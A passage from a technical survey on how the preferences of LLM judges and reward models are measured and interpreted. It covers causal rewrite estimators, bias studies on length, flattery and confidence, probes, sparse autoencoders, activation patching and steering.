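where $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability and $b$ is a constant. The value of $d_k$ shows which response the judge found to have more of attribute $k$, and it is 0 if the answer changed when the responses appeared in the opposite order.

For 19 of the judges, the regressions predicted 82% of verdicts on held-out pairs. Cao and colleagues excluded the other two because their attribute judgments depended too much on the order. Each judge's weights were stable, with a corrected correlation of at least 0.91 between estimates from separate halves of the data. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

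A judge that already prefers a response may also call it clearer and more coherent, so its attribute judgments may merely repeat its verdict. To address a related concern, Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's attribute judgments with the majority opinion of all the judges. The accuracy was still 82%, and the weights still differed. A judge's own preference therefore can't account for most of the fit, although the judges might share such preferences.

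The individual weights need more cautious interpretation. Final-answer correctness, factual accuracy, step correctness and logical validity are all on the list and often go together, so regression may divide the weight among them and make each look less important than correctness as a whole. A large weight also has little effect on verdicts if the responses rarely differ in that attribute. On average, the judges found a consistent difference in empathy in 15% of pairs, compared with 37% for final-answer correctness, so the finding about Gemma 3 doesn't mean that empathy decides more of its verdicts.

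Cao and colleagues state that the weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation. They also point out that a judge may weigh attributes differently depending on the question, which a single set of weights cannot represent.

### Why comparing averages confounds

Suppose someone wants to know whether a reward model favours positive film reviews. The simplest method is to average the scores of $n_1$ positive reviews and $n_0$ negative ones and subtract:

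$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$, and $w_i$ is 1 if the review is positive. If the negative reviews contain more typos, the difference includes the typos' effect on the reward. The difference could then be large even if the model ignored sentiment, and more data from the same source would not correct this.

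These accidental associations can change direction between datasets. Cao and colleagues found that choosing the more verbose response matched the reference label 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, therefore define what they want to measure as an average treatment effect, a term from causal inference:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

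$Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of a response that differ only in the attribute. A dataset usually contains only one, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the other, with instructions to change only the attribute.

### Rewriting twice

GPT-4o changes other things anyway. For instance, it corrects typos without being asked. An invented example shows what this does to the estimate:

| Version of the review | Score |
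|---|---|
| Original, negative with typos | 2.0 |
| Rewritten as positive, typos corrected | 3.5 |
| Rewritten back to negative, typos still corrected | 3.0 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 1.5. But the original and the second rewrite are both negative and still differ by 1.0, so most of the 1.5 comes from correcting typos. RATE compares the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, and gets an effect of 0.5.

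For each response, the estimator takes the difference

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i, 0)\big) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i, 1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 1), 0)\big) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\text{Re}(y, w)$ rewrites $y$ to have the attribute value $w$. The average of all the $\delta_i$ is the estimated effect. Researchers can also average the two groups separately, because making an unhelpful response helpful may change the score by a different amount than making a helpful one unhelpful.

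Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. They divide a response into the target attribute $W$, the features $Z$ that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and the features $\xi$ that it may change, such as the spelling. The first assumption is that the accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions. The second is that the reward is a sum of two parts:

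$$R = R_{W,Z}(x, w, z) + R_\xi(x, \xi)$$

Both rewrites then have the same expected value of $R_\xi$, which cancels in the subtraction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i] = R_{W,Z}(x_i, 1, z_i) - R_{W,Z}(x_i, 0, z_i)$$

This works even if the rewriter is inaccurate, as long as its side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Some of GPT-4o's rewrites violate this assumption. For example, it turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". The awkward phrasing comes from making a neutral text negative, so it appears in only one of the two versions. Reber and colleagues advise using only datasets in which the attribute makes sense for every text.

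The second assumption fails if the features interact. For example, a reward model might penalise typos more heavily in a positive review than in a negative one. The effect of sentiment would then differ between careless and careful writing, and RATE would measure it only in the careful writing that GPT-4o produces.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that should have no effect on the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, had a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant raised the reward to −5.6, and rewriting that version to start with a vowel again left the reward at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points, while RATE compares the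 two rewrites and gives an effect of 0.

The pattern held over the whole dataset. As Reber and colleagues increased the proportion of typos, the simple averages and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

In another test, they treated a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which they expected to be close to zero. They varied the data from an even mix to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The estimate from the simple comparison changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the RATE estimate did not drift. One rewrite can be nearly good enough when its side effects are small, but a researcher can't know this without checking. The check is fairly cheap, at about $60 for both rounds of rewriting on 25,000 reviews.

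On several leading reward models of the time, comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One of the models was an attempt to remove this bias from an earlier model. RATE's estimates indicate that the improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and that the newer model may have started to penalise complexity.

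### Length, style and confidence

People may also prefer an attribute that a metric favors, so an effect is not necessarily a fault. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore combined RATE's double rewriting with human judgments. They made responses longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Three people, four reward models and three LLM judges each compared 100 pairs per attribute.

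The models chose the list-like version 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for both vague and technical language. The LLM judges preferred flattering responses in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Like the accuracies in DEMETR, these rates don't show how large the differences in score were.

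Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that the models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, got more varied results on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one of about 171 words, then with a wordier correct one averaging 477 words. A model that scores only correctness should choose the right answer equally often in both cases. An older reward model did better when the right answer was long, but several newer ones did worse and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. Fein and colleagues think that attempts to remove the bias toward long answers went too far.

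It is therefore hard to say in general whether reward models favour length. The studies used different models and lengthened texts in different ways. No one can make an answer longer and change nothing else, because the extra words have to contain something, so the studies measure the effect of the padding, detail or repetition that a particular language model adds.

The results for confidence were more uniform. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with this hedge. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge, although a reader would be better off with it.

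Reward models can also differ because they are built on different language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible response to a prompt, then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The values these tokens expressed differed systematically between reward models based on Llama and those based on Gemma. To separate the effect of the base model from that of the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from different base models while controlling for the data.

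### Explaining a single preference

An average effect says little about why a reward model preferred one particular response to another. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain such a preference by rewriting the responses and repeating the comparison. They use 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each one, GPT-4o finds the relevant words and then makes the preferred response $y_+$ worse in that respect, or the rejected response $y_-$ better. The rewrite $y'_+$ is a counterfactual if it reverses the preference:

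$$r(x, y'_+) < r(x, y_-)$$

If the preference survives, the rewrite is a *semifactual*, which shows that the model would have made the same choice even with that change.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a request about a phone number. Two reward models both preferred a response that withheld private information to one that tried to identify the number's owner. All five of the most influential rewrites reversed the first model's preference, including those that made the response less appropriate or less assertive. Only the rewrites for sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second model's preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice, because its preference depended more on the privacy problem.

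They also calculated how often each attribute reversed a preference across many comparisons, which turns the local explanations into a general description of the model. On a dataset about harmful requests, the second model was especially sensitive to harmfulness. This makes sense because it was the only one of the three models tested that had been trained on this dataset.

This flip rate differs from an average effect because it also depends on how close the two responses' scores are. Suppose that a positive tone adds exactly 0.5 points to every review. Removing it would reverse a preference if the two responses were 0.3 points apart, but not if they were 2.0 points apart. An attribute could therefore have a higher flip rate on one dataset only because the responses there have closer scores. Jiang and colleagues also rewrite each response only once, so an accidental change in the rewrite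 could cause a reversal.

Sometimes the search finds no reversal. Jiang and colleagues found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% and 80% of comparisons on two datasets of short responses, but in 33% on HelpSteer2, where the responses are much longer.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to name the reasons for a preference directly, such as a friendlier tone or a clearer sequence of steps. To test a reason, they added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Depending on the reward model and the explainer, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' reasons passed both tests. Reasons from Jiang and colleagues' list of attributes passed in 19% to 23% of cases.

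The comparison is unfair to the older method. GPT-4o picked three attributes from the list after reading the two responses, whereas the original method rewrites the responses for all 15 attributes and observes which rewrites matter. The low pass rate mainly shows that GPT-4o guessed poorly. Even among the trained explainers' reasons, more than half failed at least one of the tests, although every reason named a difference that could plausibly have affected the score.

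## Studies of a metric's internal workings

If a friendlier tone raises a response's reward, we know that tone affects the score, but not how the reward model computes the score from the text. A developer may need to know this to repair a metric, since two metrics can miss the same negations for different internal reasons and need different repairs.

When Leiter and colleagues published their survey in 2024, almost nobody had used a metric's internals for model understanding. Studies of word importance had used gradients and attention weights, but only to explain single scores. Most of the work that has begun to fill this gap dates from 2026 and is on LLM judges and reward models with public weights. None of it explains a whole metric. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining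 neural networks to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months.

### Present, influential or used

LLM judges and most reward models are transformers, which process a text in layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activations. Attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's, and blocks called MLPs transform each vector separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The model computes its verdict from the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer.

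Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish three claims about information in these activations. Applied to a negation, they are:

- Decodability means that a researcher can tell from the activations whether the sentence contains a negation.
- Causal influence means that changing those activations changes the score.
- Causal use means that the metric relied on this information when it scored the original sentence.

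Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Position*, using Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations predict refusals, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but an earlier layer may have computed it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions. But the model may normally use a different mechanism, and the intervention may fail on new kinds of request.

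Claims on the top rung of the ladder concern a single case, such as whether the model would have refused this request if its activations had been different. Decision understanding often needs claims of this kind. Researchers can rerun a network on the same input with one change, which is rarely possible in medicine or economics. It is harder to find a change that, for example, makes the metric detect a negation it had missed and alters nothing else.

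### Judges that hold better answers than they give

A probe is a small model trained to read a property off another model's activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram used logistic regression to predict which of two answers people had preferred:

$$P(\text{first answer better}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the judge's activation vector just before the verdict. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, and the judge itself stays the same.

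Researchers tested 50 open judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. The judges agreed with the human label 45.6% of the time, even after the scores for each pair were averaged over both orders. On the easy part of the benchmark, the median judge reached 89%. Probes on the same judges' activations were right 84.6% of the time on the adversarial part.

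A probe could reach this accuracy without finding any judgment of quality. On this benchmark, choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, and a probe trained on the labels can learn that rule. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. Its accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels, so about half of the original advantage over chance had depended on surface features. The rest suggests that the activations contain something closer to quality, although the control covers only the features the researchers measured.

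The gain also varied greatly between benchmarks. These are six of the eight they tested, with a classifier that sees only the answers' lengths for comparison:

| Benchmark | Length alone | Judge's verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
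| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Probes helped most where answer length predicted the human label, and on RewardBench 2 length alone did better than the probe. Probes gave no advantage on two further benchmarks, where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric and so could not compare answers by length or position. The large gap on LLMBar is therefore not typical of how much information judges encode but don't use in their verdicts.

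Comparing the probe with the judge's verdict is also uneven, because the probe learns from human labels and the judge does not. When Mukherjee and Sitaram gave other methods the same labels, a light form of fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while the probe reached 63.4%. Fine-tuning makes better use of the labels, but it changes the judge, so it can't show what the judge already represented. A probe can show this if it is too simple to work out the answer by itself.

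### Features that track the quality of a summary

A probe uses thousands of numbers at once, and most of them mean nothing to a person, because a single number in a network typically responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ and an activation strength $z_i$. Training makes the sum match $h$ closely while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept.

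*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho et al., 2026) applied published autoencoders to the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Both models scored the 1,600 news summaries in the SummEval dataset from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Three experts had rated the same summaries, and the paper used the median of their ratings as the correct answer.

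Haldar and colleagues recorded the activations just before each rating and looked for features that were active disproportionately often on good or bad summaries. At layer 53, near the end of both networks, they found 42 to 87 such features for each criterion. Shuffling the quality labels left only 2 to 5, so chance can't explain most of them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, more features marked bad summaries than good ones. The judges may mainly respond to flaws, but the researchers point out that most SummEval criteria are worded as reasons to deduct points and that most of the dataset's summaries have high ratings.

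They then trained probes on these features with 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320. The table shows agreement with the experts on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and a negative value means systematic disagreement:

| Criterion | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
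| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes agreed with the experts better in seven of eight cases, although both differences for relevance are small relative to their uncertainty.

The gap is largest for fluency, but part of it may come from a difference in definition. The prompt told the judges that a fluent summary has no formatting problems, and all of SummEval's summaries are in lower case. A judge that deducted points for missing capitals would have followed its instructions and still disagreed with the experts, whereas a probe trained on the experts' ratings learns their standard. To allow for this, Haldar and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts the same expert ratings from the judges' own scores. Agreement improved but remained below the probe's, so the activations probably contain information about fluency that the score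 leaves out.

The features are less helpful as an explanation in words, because published descriptions of Gemma's features refer to numbers and code rather than anything a reader would recognise as coherence or fluency. Probes on the full activation vector did almost as well. The autoencoder's contribution was to reduce more than 5,000 numbers to a few dozen, but it's unclear what these mean. Haldar and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and say it doesn't show that a judge uses these features to produce a score.

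### Following an error from the text to the rating

To find out whether activations affect the score, researchers have to change them. In activation patching, they run the model on a good text and on a damaged copy, then repeat the second run with one set of activations from the first. If the score recovers, those activations carry information about the damage. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, measured the recovery as

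$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{damaged}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{damaged}}},$$

where $X$ is, for example, the expected rating. Suppose a judge expects to give 4.2 to a good summary and 2.2 to a copy with a wrong name. If patching one layer raises the second figure to 3.7, the effect is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75.

Vasava and Jiang studied two language models that other researchers had trained as evaluators, Themis (8 billion parameters) and Prometheus (7 billion). They used GPT-4o to insert single errors into news summaries. Of the eight kinds of error, four affect readability, such as a wrong tense, and four affect accuracy, such as a wrong name or an added negation. For each kind, they used 200 pairs of summaries and averaged the results over three runs.

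Both evaluators have 32 layers, numbered from 0, and the errors took a similar route through each:

1. In layers 0 to 5, the MLPs registered the error at the damaged word itself.
2. Around layers 13 to 15, attention carried information about it to the last token. In Prometheus, this band was wider.
3. In later layers, the MLPs turned that information into a rating.

To see at which layer the rating appears, Vasava and Jiang used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. The probability of the five rating tokens was close to zero until about layer 22 and then rose steeply, most sharply at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. They found the same layers when they repeated the experiment on BBC news summaries.

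Vasava and Jiang also ran the experiment on Llama-3-8B, the general language model on which Themis is based. It already had the same route from the error to the last token, and its rating appeared at layer 28. Training it as an evaluator moved this point two layers earlier and greatly reduced the effect of the lower MLPs at the last token. Themis therefore seems to have largely inherited its way of rating summaries from Llama-3-8B. They did not compare Prometheus with its base model.

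The logit lens first decodes the rating clearly at layer 26, but earlier layers may already determine it. Mukherjee and Sitaram found in 39 judges that patching could change the verdict starting at a median of 58% of the way through the network, while the lens could decode it only at 91%. Middle layers can hold the decisive information in a form that later layers use but the lens can't decode.

The study does not cover cases in which a metric misses a negation. Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs in which the error changed the rating, partly because the formula divides by that change. If a judge gives both summaries the same rating, the denominator is zero and there is no change to recover. To investigate a missed negation, a developer could instead train a probe to detect the negation at each layer. If the probe succeeds in early layers but fails in later ones, the information was probably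 lost between them. If the probe succeeds up to the last layer, the final step is more likely at fault.

### One judgment, several answer formats

Patching can also show whether a judge makes the same evaluation when the answer format changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but said they were not similar when asked for a yes or no.

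They looked for the *circuit* behind each kind of answer, meaning a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that accounts for the behaviour. Patching every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated each connection's effect. They took the difference in the sending component's activations between a clean and a corrupted prompt and multiplied it by the gradient at the receiving component. They did this for five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and five tasks: grammar, logical inference, sentence similarity, restaurant reviews and preferences between responses.

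To test the estimates directly, Feldhus and colleagues started from the corrupted prompt, restored the top-ranked connections, and measured how much of the original rating this recovered. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of it, while restoring random connections recovered almost nothing.

They then compared the circuit for giving a rating with the circuit for choosing a label. They call the overlap the *latent evaluator* and the remaining parts *task formatters*. In one comparison on Gemma 3 12B, the two circuits had 17 attention heads in total, of which three were shared, nine were used only for ratings and five only for labels.

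If the shared part does the judging, disabling it should ruin judgments but leave other abilities intact. Judgments did collapse in the four models where Feldhus and colleagues consider the evaluator separate from general knowledge. In one of these, Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on clinical knowledge questions also fell, from 78% to 48%. Disabling random components of the same number and type lowered it to 20%, so the shared part matters less for medical knowledge than an average set of components, but a 30-point loss is still large. In Gemma 3 12B, disabling the shared part lowered accuracy to 18%, compared with 56% for random components, so the same parts evidently serve both purposes.

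The most direct test of the theory moves a judgment from one format to the other. Feldhus and colleagues copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt that led to a rating of 5 into a prompt that would normally lead to a negative label. The table shows how often the label became positive:

| Model | Logical inference | Sentence similarity | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 100% | 66% |
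| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 5% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | – | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1% | 97% | 1% |

For Qwen2.5 7B, this is strong evidence that a judgment made for a rating can also produce a label. Most of the other transfers failed. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to the task formatters, which in logical inference have to choose between three labels instead of two, but they acknowledge that the evaluator's own activations may instead depend on the format in these models. Their evidence for the first explanation is that shifting the activations along a single direction still changed the answer in cases where copying the whole pattern did not. This makes their account of why formats disagree plausible for the other models, though it is well supported only for Qwen2.5 7B.

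### Steering a score up and down

Steering means shifting activations along a chosen direction. Xu, Li and colleagues used it in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) to study why irrelevant remarks change a judge's score. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added seven kinds of cue, such as a claim about the author or the opinion of earlier reviewers. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

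Unfavourable cues had a much larger effect than favourable ones. As a judge, Llama 3.1 8B lowered an answer's score by an average of 1.56 points when a note said that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. It also lowered the score, by about half a point, when a note said that 92% had found the answer helpful.

For three of the judges, Xu and colleagues compared the activations for the same answer with and without a cue. They used pairs in which the score had moved by at least two points and estimated the direction $v$ in which the activations typically shifted. Then they added a multiple of that direction at one layer $l$ and let the model finish as usual:

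$$h'_l = h_l + \alpha v$$

With a positive $\alpha$, clean answers got scores like those of answers with an unfavourable cue. With a negative $\alpha$, answers with the cue returned to nearly their original scores. At least 93% of outputs remained valid, so the score changes did not come from simply making the judge malfunction.

Random directions of the same length changed the scores by less than a tenth as much. When Xu and colleagues applied the direction for one kind of cue to another kind, it had less than half the effect of the correct direction, but about three to four times that of a random one. The directions are therefore partly specific to each kind of cue and partly shared. The shared part could be a general tendency towards low scores, which would change the score whether or not anyone had mentioned reviewers.

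Xu and colleagues conclude that the direction is sufficient to move the score, but do not claim that the judge normally uses it or relies on it alone. The reverse experiment doesn't settle whether it does, because subtracting a fixed amount along the direction might raise the score of any answer. Subtracting the same amount from answers without a cue would help to show whether the subtraction removes the cue's effect or just raises scores in general.

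Removing part of a model tests whether a bias depends on that part. Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the attention heads most involved in judges' preference for answers in a particular position. On ordinary inputs, this reduced the preference by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they switched off random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the preference by 51% on others. The heads were therefore necessary for part of the bias in those judges. Removing the direction that represents length eliminated the length bias but did not improve agreement with people.

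Xu and colleagues also used the position of an answer's activations along the bias directions to predict whether a cue would lower the answer's score. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, this method had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. Such predictions require only a reliable correlation, so they don't depend on a claim about causes.

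### Splitting a reward into features

Reward models have an advantage over LLM judges for this kind of research, because their last step is usually a weighted sum. If $h$ is the final activation vector, the reward is

$$r = w^\top h + b.$$

Anything that divides $h$ into parts therefore divides the reward as well.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around this idea. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, removed all the later layers and calculated the reward directly from the features:

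$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

They then trained the remaining language model and the weights $w_i$ on ordinary preference pairs. The larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. GPT-4o named each feature based on passages that activated it.

The weights below are from SARM, while the activations are invented for a response that explains a calculation but includes some dangerous advice:

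| Feature | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | 30 | +0.0240 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | 10 | +0.0071 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | 20 | −0.0175 |
| Total | | | 0.0136 |

Without the harmful advice and with everything else unchanged, the reward would be 0.0311. The contributions explain one decision, while the weights apply to every response and so describe the model.

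The names given to the features are not exact, unlike the arithmetic. One of the passages that activated "ethical considerations" was a polite offer to answer further questions. A feature called "derogatory and offensive" was active on advice to live frugally and use aliases. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic descriptions of features can score well even when the features come from random structure. A name that fits several examples is therefore a hypothesis that still has to be tested on new texts.

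Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant. Rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, while rewards for other responses hardly changed. Changing a feature's weight can affect only responses in which the feature is active, so the result largely confirms that this feature is active mainly in good answers to safety questions. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork reward model with 7.5 billion parameters. Replacing SARM's autoencoder with an untrained layer of the same size lowered its score to 68.4.

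### What the autoencoder leaves out

SARM avoids a problem that arises when researchers explain an existing reward model. They can't remove its later layers, so they have to reconstruct $h$ from features, and the reconstruction leaves an error $e$. *reward-lens* gives the approximate version of the formula. With the error written out, it becomes

$$r = \sum_i z_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top b_{\text{dec}} + b + w^\top e,$$

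where $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the autoencoder's constant term. The number $w^\top d_i$ states how much one unit of feature $i$ adds to the reward.

The overall size of $e$ is not enough to judge the explanation, as a small example shows. Let $w = (2, -1)$ and both constants be zero. Feature 1 points along $(1, 0)$ with activation 1.5, and feature 2 along $(0, 1)$ with activation 0.5. They contribute 3.0 and −0.5, for a total of 2.5. If the error is $(0.1, -0.2)$, it adds 0.4, so the true reward is 2.9 and the features leave out about a seventh of it. An error of $(0.1, 0.2)$ has the same length but adds zero. Researchers should therefore report the missing reward, $w^\top e$, along with the usual reconstruction error.

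Zhang and colleagues do not report the reconstruction error of SARM's autoencoder. This error limits how much the features reveal about the original Llama activations, but it does not affect SARM's sum, which uses the features directly. *reward-lens* gives no figure either, because it only proposes the split into features as a future experiment. *IR³* (2026) uses the same weights, $w^\top d_i$, for what it calls a reward scorecard, but applies them to a reconstructed reward function. The scorecard can therefore differ from the original reward model because of errors in that reconstruction or in the split into features.

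### A large contribution can have a small effect

Even a complete split of the reward shows only what each component adds directly at the end. Suppose component A adds 2 points to a reward. If a researcher removes A, a later component compensates by adding 1.5 more points, so the reward falls by only 0.5. Component B adds nothing directly but supplies the information that A needs, and removing B also lowers the reward by 0.5. The split credits A with 2 points and B with none, although their causal effects are equal.

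*reward-lens* compares the two measures on Skywork and ArmoRM, two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. For one pair of responses in each of three categories, it ranks all 64 attention and MLP blocks by their contribution to the reward and by the effect of patching them. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's last MLP made the largest contribution (5.6 points), while patching its first MLP had the largest effect (30.3).

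Three pairs per model are very few, and the figure of 30.3 is suspicious because the average difference in reward between two helpfulness responses was only 6.4 points. Replacing the first MLP's output for a whole text with its output for a different text may have given the later layers an input they could not process. In that case, the figure would reflect this disruption as well as the importance of the information. The library includes a check for activations that are unlike any in normal use.

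Mukherjee and Sitaram studied the same question with much more data. Across 41 LLM judges, they compared components' direct contributions to the verdict with the effects of switching them off. The rank correlation was 0.31, and it was similar for five reward models. They traced the gap mainly to indirect effects, which made up 82% of the total in their analysis of bias. A component can change what later components do without adding much to the verdict itself, so its direct contribution doesn't include these effects. Developers can use a table of contributions to choose which components to examine, but before removing one they should switch it off and score the texts again.
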